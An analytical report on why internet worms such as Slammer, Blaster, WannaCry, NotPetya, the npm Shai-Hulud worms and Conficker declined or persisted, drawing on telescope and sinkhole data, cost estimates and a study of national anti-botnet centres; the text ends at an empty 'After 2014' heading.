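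*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. A worm starting from one machine could not plausibly have found so many so quickly, so the attacker must have used a list of targets or machines already under control. The number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) shows that a programming error in the worm's random number generator prevented it from ever producing about 10 per cent of internet addresses, so roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped.

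Witty destroyed data on the machines it infected. It sent 20,000 copies of itself, chose one of eight possible disk numbers at random and, if that disk existed, overwrote about 65,000 bytes at a random position. Then it started again. Eventually this would damage something the machine needed to run.

Half the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. Shannon and Moore believed that crashes were the main reason, and that filtering and cleaning also contributed. The worm's speed gives some reason to doubt that crashes mattered most. About 61 per cent of infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second. At 60 a second, the worm would have overwritten a block on a machine with one disk about every 44 minutes, or roughly one megabyte in 12 hours. It damaged faster machines sooner, but many slow ones could have kept running for more than 12 hours unless a write hit an essential file.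 Their owners may well have disconnected or restarted them before they crashed.

### Separating the causes of decline

A worm stops growing when it runs out of vulnerable machines or the network becomes congested, but infected machines stay infected until something else removes the worm or stops it from running.

| Cause | Effect | Clearest case | What traffic shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted pool | Growth ends | Witty after 45 minutes | Few new sources, continued scanning |
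| Self-made congestion | Growth slows | Slammer within its first minutes | Scanning levels off earlier than the logistic model predicts |
| No foothold on disk | A restart removes the worm but not the flaw | Code Red | Silence, sometimes followed by reinfection |
| Filtering | Less traffic gets through | Slammer | Silence, even from machines still infected |
| Patching | The pool shrinks | Code Red in August 2001 | Silence; a direct check is needed to find the patch |
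| Built-in end date | Copies stop at a set time | Code Red in July 2001 | A sudden drop at that time |
| Destruction of hosts | Infected machines crash | Witty | Silence |

Researchers can use network telescope data to identify a worm's end date and the early effects of congestion. If they allow for changing addresses, they can also tell when the pool of vulnerable machines is nearly exhausted. They cannot distinguish the effects of restarts, filtering, patching and crashes using these data alone. Timing sometimes helps, as when traffic falls just after operators install filters, but owners usually start cleaning their machines in the same hours.

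Code Red II stopped at its built-in end date while many servers were still vulnerable. In March 2003 a version appeared with two bytes changed so that it would no longer stop, but by then most of those servers were no longer vulnerable. *Code Red II Variant on the Prowl* (Fisher, 2003) reported that this version had infected only a few machines because most administrators had patched their servers. F-Secure's *Worm:W32/CodeRed.F* described the remaining vulnerable machines as mostly forgotten web servers and home computers without a firewall.

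Blaster initially declined about as fast as Witty. It appeared on 11 August 2003 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Unlike Witty, it did not overwrite disks, and it started again whenever an infected computer restarted. A University of Michigan telescope covering 1/256 of the internet recorded a peak of nearly 15,000 scanning addresses an hour, after which the number halved about every 12 hours. This initial decline was largely over before 18 August, when Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster, appeared. Witty's rapid decline is therefore consistent with crashes, but could have happened without them.

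### How long the traffic lasted

Blaster fits the definition of burnout, but it did not disappear. Its numbers at first halved every 12 hours, but the decline levelled off after about four days. Had the halving continued, the numbers would have dropped by a factor of more than 250 in four days and the worm would soon have died out. In August and September 2004, a year after the outbreak, the Michigan telescope still recorded up to 500 addresses an hour and 4,100 a day, or 3 to 4 per cent of the outbreak's peaks.

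Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004 and reported that it had cleaned 8 million computers that month, yet the telescope's count hardly changed. Perhaps the people who ran the tool were not the ones whose machines were still scanning the internet. The telescope's view was also incomplete. For nearly 95 per cent of the networks then connected, neither the telescope nor a large collection of firewall logs recorded any Blaster activity.

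Some 99.5 per cent of the addresses recorded in 2004 had not appeared during the outbreak. Because providers can give the same computer a new address, the Michigan researchers also compared blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, of which 73 per cent were new, and blocks of 65,536, of which 37 per cent were new. Some infected computers must have moved to other networks, but the size of the change suggests population persistence, in which a worm infects new machines as owners clean or discard old ones. According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005, though few came from computers with the Windows XP update that switched on a firewall by default.

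Code Red's built-in schedule interrupted the July 2001 outbreak, and the worm returned within two weeks, so "burnout" is a misleading description of that summer. In November, *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported that Code Red was still a plague but that Code Red II was dead. The following May, *Aging Worms Still Crawl, Threaten Net* (Costello, 2002) quoted Song as saying that Code Red II infections were growing every month and that he did not know why. Machines with wrong clocks could have kept Code Red II going past its end date, as they had with Code Red. Other security experts in the article blamed people who were connecting new, unpatched servers to the internet. In the models, such an inflow can sustain a worm. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experts had no measurements of the inflow and one company was seeing slightly fewer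 infections.

Slammer collapsed on its first day but was still active in October 2010, when Kevin Liston, a volunteer at the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, organised a month-long campaign to report infected machines to their owners and providers. *SQL Slammer Clean-up* (Liston, 2010) reports 54 sources on the first day of the campaign and 79 at the end. Of 47 machines that appeared on more than ten days, about 13 seemed to have gone silent, and two were possible new infections. There was no comparison group, so some of the 13 might have gone silent anyway.

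The larger fall in Slammer attacks came the following March. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) reported that each day the worm had been attacking at least 200,000 of the machines Kaspersky monitored. On 9 March the number of machines attacked dropped more than tenfold, to around 15,000. The number of computers sending the worm fell by less, from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March.

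Kaspersky considered and rejected three explanations for the drop in Slammer attacks. The earthquake in Japan came two days too late, and few of the attacks had been directed at Japan. Microsoft had just released patches, but none were for SQL Server, and machines still infected after eight years were evidently not receiving updates. Kaspersky ruled out filtering by a large provider because no single provider served all the countries where attacks had fallen. This last argument is weaker, because Slammer sends packets to random addresses worldwide, so blocking a few prolific machines in one network would reduce attacks everywhere.

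Firewall logs support the idea that a few machines sent much of the Slammer traffic. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) lists 60,921 reports from 140 sources on 8 March and 1,411 reports from 49 sources on 11 March. The average fell from 435 reports per source to 29, so the busiest sources had largely disappeared. A reader at RWTH Aachen University reported that a single address had produced two-thirds of the Slammer traffic recorded there between 8 and 10 March. Nobody established why these machines stopped sending, but traffic could fall this steeply without a mass clean-up.

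Later reports of Slammer's return have the same weakness. Check Point, a security company, announced a massive rise in Slammer attacks between 28 November and 4 December 2016, directed at 172 countries. It said the worm had barely appeared for a decade, which Kaspersky's figures contradict. A Check Point manager told SC Media that the company had seen attempts to spread but not the worm on an infected machine, so it could not tell whether anyone had changed the code. *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm using network telescope* (Chindipha and Irwin, 2017) found a steady flow of Slammer-like packets at two network telescopes between 2014 and 2016. The worm may never have gone away, or somebody may have released it again.

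Check Point's *April's Most Wanted Malware* (2017) listed Slammer among the three most common malware families again, affecting 4 per cent of businesses. This does not necessarily mean that many computers were infected, since a single infected computer could reach far more than 4 per cent of businesses in a month. At Slammer's early average of 4,000 infection attempts a second, one machine makes as many attempts in 12 days as there are internet addresses.

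In early 2023, Kristoff monitored about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks and received no Slammer packets. One infected machine scanning at the average 2003 rate would have hit one of those systems about once an hour, unless faults in the worm's random number generator kept it from targeting them. He concluded that the worm was dead for all practical purposes, but allowed that copies might survive on private networks or behind filters. Some filters from 2003, including one at Northwestern University, were still in place and could have blocked an infected machine's scans from reaching his systems.

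## Case reports of worms stopped within days: WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2025 npm worms

Traffic records don't clearly show why Slammer and Witty declined so fast, but researchers know much more about what limited three later outbreaks. WannaCry contained a check that let a researcher halt it, NotPetya stayed mostly inside company networks, and the owner of the npm software registry deleted the packages infected by the 2025 worms. WannaCry and the npm worms later came back in altered forms.

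### WannaCry

EternalBlue is an attack program that exploits a flaw in the file-sharing service of older Windows versions. It needs no password and no action by the user, and it gives the attacker full control of the machine. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had it by 2012 and used it for espionage until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, date the main events as follows:

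| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot yet spread by itself |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch, after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry breaks out; a researcher sets off its kill switch about seven hours later |
| 27 June | NotPetya breaks out |

WannaCry combined a program that spread with one that encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. When the spreading program reached a machine, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. If it got an answer, it quit. Otherwise it set itself to start with Windows, attacked other machines on the local network and at random internet addresses, and ran the encryption program. At first nobody had registered the address, so the check didn't stop the worm.

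The outbreak began at about 08:00 UTC. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time and obtained a copy of the worm. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), his account under his pen name, describes how he ran it on a test machine, noticed the unregistered address and registered it. He routinely registered such addresses to use as sinkholes, and had registered several thousand in the past year. He did not know that doing so would stop the worm, and a colleague at first concluded that it had set off the encryption. Hutchins settled the question by running WannaCry twice. It did nothing when the address was reachable, and encrypted his files when the address was blocked.

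Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy defence against researchers. Some test systems answer every web request, so an answer from an unregistered address would be a sign that somebody was studying the worm. Whatever its purpose, the check worked as a kill switch, a built-in condition that makes malware stop. Police have since deliberately used botnets' own shutdown commands.

The registration of WannaCry's kill-switch address owed less to chance than the story suggests. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers commonly register such addresses, so somebody was bound to register this one. Keeping it online was harder, because attackers, including operators of a Mirai botnet, flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic. An outage would have let WannaCry resume.

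Hutchins also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Two altered versions appeared on 14 May. One looked up a new address, which the researcher Matt Suiche, writing as msuiche (2017), registered. The other had no kill switch, but its encryption program was damaged, so it could spread but not encrypt files. On 15 May Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry* (2017) that the company had registered another address, which was receiving one connection a second.

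### Infections after the kill switch

Most of the encryption stopped on 12 May, but WannaCry kept breaking into machines. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks later, reported contacts from about 727,000 addresses and estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. A follow-up in December, also titled *WannaCry* (2017), put the total at about 900 million contacts, with at least 100 million more each month.

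These contacts greatly overstate the number of machines. A machine that reached the address stopped running the worm but remained unpatched, so an infected neighbour could break in again and cause another contact. One organisation had a single infection on 18 May and had produced almost 150,000 contacts by 25 May. Kryptos Logic guessed that these came from between 15,000 and 150,000 machines.

The original worm must also have kept spreading from some machines, although any copy that reached the address quit. These were most likely machines that could not reach the address because some firewalls and internet providers had blocked it, believing it was harmful.

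Kryptos Logic's explanation for the continued activity partly matches the model in which new vulnerable machines keep arriving. Companies and cloud providers were setting up computers from copies of Windows made before the patch, and WannaCry could infect these computers before they downloaded updates. Kryptos Logic also blamed owners who had never patched, and firewall changes that exposed machines the worm could not reach before. It did not measure how much each cause contributed.

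Computers without vendor support played a smaller part in WannaCry's spread than many people assumed. In Kryptos Logic's tests, the worm's attack on Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, either crashed the machine or failed, and never infected it. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie reports that over 97 per cent of detections during the outbreak came from Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. WannaCry therefore spread in 2017 mostly through machines whose owners could have patched them.

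### The variants that survived

Mackenzie examined 5.1 million WannaCry attacks that Sophos software blocked on unpatched computers between October and December 2018. The original file accounted for only 40 of them. The rest involved more than 12,000 altered files. He obtained 2,725 of these, which accounted for 97.8 per cent of the attacks. All 2,725 bypassed the kill switch and had a damaged archive where the encryption program should have been. The most common was the crippled version that had appeared on 14 May 2017.

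Its damaged archive probably helped this version last. When WannaCry encrypted a computer, the owner knew at once and had to repair or reinstall it. Owners had little reason to act against a version that only spread, so they removed it at a lower rate. WannaCry's later history is therefore good evidence that a worm can outlive its destructive part, but not that a destructive worm can last for years.

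The near-absence of the original file seems to conflict with the kill switch data. Jamie Hankins, who ran the kill switch with Hutchins, said that it prevented about 60 million detonations in June 2019 alone. Both observations can be correct, because Mackenzie's data came only from networks with Sophos customers, and a few original copies repeatedly attacking the same unpatched machines could produce many contacts.

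A WannaCry variant can be expensive even if it encrypts nothing. In August 2018 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC connected a new production tool to its network without checking it for malware. One such variant spread from the tool to other unpatched Windows machines, which crashed or kept restarting. TSMC halted production at several factories and expected to lose about 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

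WannaCry is still among the ransomware families that security companies detect most often. It made up as much as 40.5 per cent of ESET's ransomware detections in 2020, and numbers then fell, according to IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* ranks it third, with 5.87 per cent of users attacked by ransomware, and Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* ranks it second. As with Slammer's later rankings, a few infected machines could account for many of these attacks.

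### NotPetya

NotPetya began when Russian state hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. They had started work on the worm in December 2016. According to SC Magazine's *Cisco Talos NotPetya analysis*, they got in with a stolen administrator password about six weeks before the outbreak and added a back door to the updates that M.E.Doc sent its customers. ESET (2017) thought it very unlikely that the hackers could have done this without access to the program's source code. They used the back door to install NotPetya at about 09:00 UTC on 27 June.

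From there the worm spread by itself over each victim's internal network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists four methods: EternalBlue, a second stolen NSA attack called EternalRomance, and two ordinary Windows administration tools. NotPetya took passwords from the memory of an infected computer and used them with these tools to log in to other machines. The March patch fixed the flaws that the two NSA attacks exploited but did not stop logins with valid passwords, so one vulnerable machine could expose a network of patched ones. NotPetya then encrypted the machines beyond recovery, although it displayed a ransom demand.

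NotPetya could infect only networks that ran M.E.Doc and the networks connected to them because, unlike WannaCry, it did not try random internet addresses. It declined with little action from defenders, since it ran out of new networks to infect and disabled the machines it was spreading from. Soon after the outbreak, the security company eSentire described its activity as winding down.

NotPetya could also reach computers outside Ukraine through company networks. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and NotPetya spread from there across Maersk's global network. The only surviving copy of data that Maersk needed to rebuild was on a domain controller in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. About three-quarters of all infections were in Ukraine. The commonly cited worldwide total of roughly 670,000 infections is uncertain because it is based on one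 anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 in Ukraine.

### What the two worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure, the firmer of the two, relies on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the businesses those companies supplied. The study's total leaves out losses to governments and Ukrainian companies, but it also includes some sales that must have gone to competitors or taken place later. A second method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya had cost his country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion.

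Halstead and Righetti estimated the cost of WannaCry in two ways. Scaling up a study of costs to English hospitals gave about $1 billion, and multiplying 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per machine gave an upper limit of $4 billion. They have little confidence in either estimate.

### Could either worm have cost $100 billion?

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to the code could have brought the damage from either worm close to $100 billion. WannaCry would have needed to lose its kill switch, and NotPetya would have needed to use EternalBlue between networks as well as inside them. They compare several rough calculations:

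| Assumption | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry doubles every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours, with no machines patched | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Growth never slows, and every machine costs the same |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion | The claim about Ukraine is unverified |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Covers replacement only |
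| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion | The imagined worm arrives by email |

The third calculation contains an error. It assumes 100 million destroyed computers at $500 each, which comes to $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti give the most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios, because defenders would have reacted and a company that has already shut down loses little more when further computers fail.

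Removing WannaCry's kill switch was certainly a small change. Outsiders did it within two days, in some versions by altering two bytes. The effect of releasing the worm without a kill switch is much less certain, but if it had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have infected ten times as many machines four hours later, so damage of around $10 billion is plausible.

But a doubling time of 1.2 hours does not fit the start of the outbreak. At that rate, growing from one machine to 230,000 takes 21 hours, and WannaCry had only seven hours to spread. Either it started from about 4,000 machines or it spread faster at first and then slowed down. The figure of 230,000 is also doubtful. Kryptos Logic suspected that a similar, widely reported figure of 200,000 came from its own sinkhole, which recorded nothing until the kill switch was on.

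To cause $100 billion in costs, WannaCry would have had to encrypt about 36 million machines at the cost per machine in the Lloyd's scenarios, or 6 million at NotPetya's. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of 400 million computers with Windows 8 or older, but many of these had the patch or were behind firewalls. Nobody measured how many computers WannaCry could have reached. In the logistic model, a worm with 230,000 infections and a doubling time of 1.2 hours would infect half of a pool of 50 million computers in about nine hours, and half of a pool of 10 million in six to seven hours. The size of the pool would therefore have mattered more than the speed of patching. It was also Friday evening in Europe, and many office computers were off.

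The figure of 14 to 16 million averted infections cannot fill the gap. It counts repeated break-ins at the same machine as separate infections, and it leaves out every machine that those victims would have gone on to infect.

The argument about NotPetya is weaker. By 27 June the patch was 105 days old and WannaCry had given owners six weeks of warning, so eSentire thought EternalBlue was probably less effective than in May. NotPetya also relied heavily on stolen passwords, which are of little use for breaking into an unrelated company. Random scanning would have carried it into more networks, and it could have devastated each of them, but no evidence indicates how many. Either worm could have caused $100 billion in damage, though the evidence for this is stronger for WannaCry. One outbreak cannot show how often the same code would do as much harm if it were released again.

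### BlueKeep

On 14 May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop service of Windows 7 and older versions. Like the flaw behind EternalBlue, it let an attacker take over a machine without a password. Microsoft warned that it could lead to another WannaCry and released patches even for Windows XP. A scan two weeks later found nearly a million vulnerable machines on the open internet, but no large worm followed.

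The quality of the available attack code explains this better than the number of targets, since Slammer spread with only 75,000. EternalBlue, which NSA specialists had spent nearly a year developing and then used for years, reached criminals a month after the patch. For BlueKeep, outsiders had to develop their own attack, and a public version appeared only in September 2019, almost four months after the patch. It worked on a few versions of Windows, needed details about the target's memory, and often crashed the machine. A crash lowers a worm's reproduction number, because the machine does not pass on the infection and its owner may investigate.

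In late October attackers used BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency miners. Crashing honeypots revealed the attacks. The attackers appear to have worked through a list of vulnerable addresses, and their malware did not spread by itself. People who want to make money from infected machines may not want a worm that attracts as much attention as WannaCry did.

This fits Halstead and Righetti's view that destructive worms are limited mainly by the supply of powerful attack programs. They note that WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the data they use, both followed the Shadow Brokers leak within months. But good attack code alone does not produce a destructive worm. EternalRocks, a worm of May 2017, used seven of the leaked NSA tools but carried no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within weeks after press coverage. Poor attack code, patching and lack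 of motive could each help explain why no BlueKeep worm appeared, and one case is not enough to tell which was decisive. Case reports also over-represent worms that spread, because researchers rarely investigate failed ones.

### Self-spreading packages on npm

npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages, or ready-made pieces of JavaScript code. It belongs to GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. In mid-September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through it. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script in the package searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages that the key controlled and published them as new versions. Somebody had to install a package at each step, so this is a worm in a slightly loose sense, but nobody had to start the malware knowingly.

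GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained the worm's known code. A second version in late November infected several hundred more. It ran before installation finished and could delete the user's files if it found no usable keys. The registry removed those packages too.

Deleting a package from npm immediately stops new downloads of it from the registry, whereas the patch against EternalBlue protected computers only as their owners installed it. But deletion does not cancel stolen keys or clean computers that have already run the worm. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases from the security company Sygnia in which victims had also been using their own infected packages internally. When they rebuilt a system and reinstalled their software, they could reinstall the worm too.

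The deletions also didn't stop people from reusing the code. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, counts several waves of a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud among the outbreaks of 2026. Another variant, ChainDrop, appeared in August and started from a compromised GitHub account, according to Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported that it affected over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, put the number at over 1,300. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title measure the packages' popularity, and most of those installs would have been of clean versions.

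Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new package releases, after 111 days without a sighting. It looks like the same lineage persisted, although an infection could have been overlooked during that gap.

Some newer versions also do damage when victims try to remove them. On 8 October 2026 a variant infected the official npm package of Tensorlake. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that it stole keys for cloud services and settings for Anthropic's Claude before the registry withdrew the package. The variant also installed a program that monitored the stolen GitHub keys and deleted the user's home directory if anybody cancelled them. Cancelling stolen keys is normally the first step in a clean-up, but here victims had to find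 and disable the program first, which gave the attacker more time to use the keys.

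## Six years of sinkhole data on Conficker

Conficker infected millions of Windows computers in 2008 and 2009. Its operators stopped using it within months, but infected machines kept contacting the defenders' sinkholes for years. Because the sinkhole logs cover six years, researchers can use them to measure how fast an infection declines when nobody is running it.

### How it spread

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let an attacker run code on a Windows machine without a password. It released the patch ahead of its usual monthly update because attackers already had working code. Conficker A, the first version of the worm, appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 computers an hour tried to break into addresses that the research institute SRI International was monitoring, close to the usual number. By nine the next morning the figure was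 115,000. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Conficker A spread only through this flaw. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, note that an error in its random number generator meant it never tried about three-quarters of internet addresses. Conficker B, released on 29 December, also tried over 240 common passwords on other machines in the same network and copied itself to USB sticks. When somebody plugged in an infected stick, Windows offered an option labelled "Open folder to view files" that ran the worm.

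After version B appeared, the patch alone no longer made a computer immune, because the worm could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they copied the files back.

Conficker was also harder to notice than Slammer. It used little bandwidth, switched off Windows updates and anti-virus programs, and blocked the websites of security companies. All of this lowered the removal rate.

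### The daily list of web addresses

Each infected machine looked for instructions by taking the date from a large website such as Google or Yahoo and feeding it into a formula that produced 250 random-looking domain names. Machines with the same version got the same list each day. They tried the names every few hours and downloaded a program if they found one. The operators could reach the whole botnet by registering one name on one day, so defenders had to control all 250 every day to stop them. Versions A and B used different constants, so their lists did not overlap.

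Researchers soon worked out the formula and could calculate the lists months ahead. In early 2009 Microsoft, several security companies and the operators of endings such as .com and .org formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block every name. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees, and the Chinese registry agreed to block the names ending in .cn. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it held every name on the lists for the next ten days, and it pointed the names at sinkholes.

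The operators responded with version C. From 1 April it generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, mostly national, and each machine tried 500 of the names. A single name that defenders overlooked would therefore reach only about 1 per cent of the machines that day, but those machines could pass an update directly to others. The Working Group had less than three weeks to persuade over 100 national registries to help, and most did. Nearly a million machines still moved to version C in March, some of them through names the group had missed.

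In April the operators used version C to install a spam program and fake anti-virus software, which close to a million people paid for. That was their last known update. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake software, but the worm's author was still unidentified when the Rendon Group wrote its history of the worm.

Members of the Working Group saw keeping the operators out of the botnet as their biggest success and the cleanup of infected machines as their biggest failure. In February 2009, some had believed they only needed to keep the botnet inactive until owners installed the patch.

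New infections, and not just neglected old ones, probably kept versions A and B going, which may explain why waiting was not enough. Both versions could still spread, and they levelled off at about 6 million addresses. The Rendon Group lists no way for version C to break into clean machines, and the number of addresses with that version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a half-life of roughly five or six months. However, fake anti-virus warnings would have alerted many owners of machines with version C, which may also have contributed to its decline.

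### From addresses to a rate of decline

Estimates of Conficker's absolute size were unreliable. In early February 2009, Porras and his colleagues estimated under 1 million active infections for version A and under 3 million for version B, although they had recorded 4.7 million and 6.7 million IP addresses in total. F-Secure estimated a peak of 15 million machines. Later analysts disagreed on whether address counts overstated or understated the number of machines. The Rendon Group estimated that about 6 million addresses represented 5 to 13 million machines, whereas SecurityWeek took 4 million addresses a day to mean about 2 million machines.

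Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, avoided this problem by measuring rates of change. They used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries, made up of OECD and European Union members and other countries with many infections. They excluded India because providers there put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia because its data had long gaps.

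For each country, Asghari and his colleagues calculated the average number of different IP addresses seen per hour. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. An hourly count misses many machines, but this does not affect the rate of decline if the share missed stays about the same from year to year. The researchers also discarded the 10% of weekly values that differed most from those in the surrounding two months, mostly the result of sinkholes being offline, and divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers.

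They then fitted a curve in two parts. Up to the peak, infections follow the logistic curve. After it, they fall by a constant percentage, so that *t* weeks after a peak of height *H* the number is

*H* e^(−δ*t*),

where δ is the weekly decay rate. The half-life is 0.693/δ weeks. The curve fitted every country closely, with *R*² between 0.95 and 1. The Kermack–McKendrick model fitted less well in almost all countries, and in some of them quite different settings matched the data about equally well, which would have made its removal rates impossible to compare.

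Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, two years after the patch. The peak ranged from 0.01 per cent of broadband subscribers to over 1 per cent, with a median of 0.1 per cent. The decay rates imply the following times, if the decline continues at the same pace:

| Weekly decay rate | Decline in a year | Half-life | Time to fall to 1% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | about 18 years |
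| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | about 10 years |
| over 0.013 (fast countries) | over 50% | under a year | under 7 years |

The number of machines infected with Blaster halved every 12 hours at first. Conficker's typical half-life was a year and a half, about a thousand times longer, and nearly a million machines were still infected with it at the end of the records.

Asghari and his colleagues call δ a cleanup rate, but it measures cleanup minus new infections. It equals γ − β*S* in the notation of the earlier models, so the true removal rate γ may be much higher. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. If about 5 million machines were infected and the total was roughly steady, the average infection lasted 100 days, which implies a removal rate of 7 per cent a week, about eight times the median decay rate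 of later years. Both inputs are rough and spread must have slowed by 2011, but the long half-life does not mean a typical machine stayed infected for a year and a half.

### National anti-botnet centres

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national anti-botnet programmes. These programmes typically collect data on infected machines from sinkholes and other sources and pass it to internet providers, which warn their customers. The programmes also offer removal tools on a website, and the German centre, botfrei, ran a telephone helpline. Finland had had a similar arrangement since 2005.

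Asghari and his colleagues found no visible effect from national anti-botnet programmes. Decay rates in countries with programmes were scattered among those in countries without them. A rank test gave a *p*-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. Countries with programmes tended to have low infection peaks, but so did similarly wealthy countries without them.

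Most infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, the programmes' main partners, so the programmes had not simply targeted the wrong networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the Conficker data. The providers may not have acted on it, because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless and helping customers costs money. Two North American providers that warned their customers reported that some ignored repeated messages and others were soon reinfected.

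Differences between countries in the height of the peak were easier to explain. Countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista had higher peaks, with a correlation of 0.55. To allow for this, Asghari and his colleagues divided each peak by the market share of the two systems and fitted the result, *h*, to two national indicators:

log *h* = α + β₁ × (technological development) + β₂ × (software piracy).

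The first indicator is a United Nations agency's index of access to information technology and skill in using it. The second is an industry estimate of the share of software that is unlicensed. Together they accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in log *h*. At equal levels of piracy, countries one standard deviation below average in development had 2.2 times as many infections per user as countries one standard deviation above average. The corresponding ratio for high piracy compared with low piracy was 5.5. People with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy, although Microsoft said it supplied security updates to them too.

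This regression covers only the peak, so it does not show that development or licensed software made cleanup faster, although Asghari and his colleagues write in their conclusions as if national factors had influenced both the peak and the cleanup. For the decay rate they tested a different explanation, that infections disappear when people replace their computers. Conficker's decline correlated only weakly with that of XP and Vista, at 0.26, and in many countries it was slower than the fall in the two systems' market share. Conficker's victims were apparently less likely than other users to upgrade. Part of the gap could also arise because market share falls when people buy an additional computer and keep the old one.

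### What the comparison can show about the centres

The result is good evidence against a large effect on cleanup, but only weak evidence that the programmes had no effect at all. With only six or seven countries in one group, a test like this would miss even a difference of one standard deviation in decay rates about a third of the time. Governments also did not choose at random whether to set up a programme, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

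Timing is a bigger difficulty. Staff at eco, the industry association behind botfrei, told the researchers that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. By then, the owners who were easiest to reach had probably cleaned their machines, so the centre was left with the hardest cases. Infections in most countries did not begin to fall until about the end of that year, so there was no decline before the centre opened to compare with the decline afterwards. Programmes that began before Conficker, such as Finland's, might have lowered the peak number of infections, but a comparison of decay rates would not detect that.

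National totals can also hide an effect on particular networks. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers already ran their own cleanup programmes, the share of infections on consumer providers' networks fell from 72 per cent in 2010 to 37 per cent in 2013. Infections there therefore fell by a factor 4.4 times as large as on other Dutch networks. In the countries without national programmes, the figure was 1.4. The Dutch result is what one would expect if the providers' work had helped, though Asghari and his colleagues treat the Netherlands as a minor exception. Other things may have changed on Dutch networks in those years, so trials in which providers quarantine only some infected customers are a better test.

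Centres still tend to report how much they do rather than how many infections they prevent. The German centre counted visits to its website and cleanup actions. New Kerala's *CERT-In Handled 29 Lakh Cyber Attacks in 2025, Wins Global Praise* gives similar figures for India's centre, which covers 98 per cent of the country's internet users and has counted nearly 9 million downloads of its removal tools. A download does not show that a machine was infected or that it stayed clean.

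### After 2014

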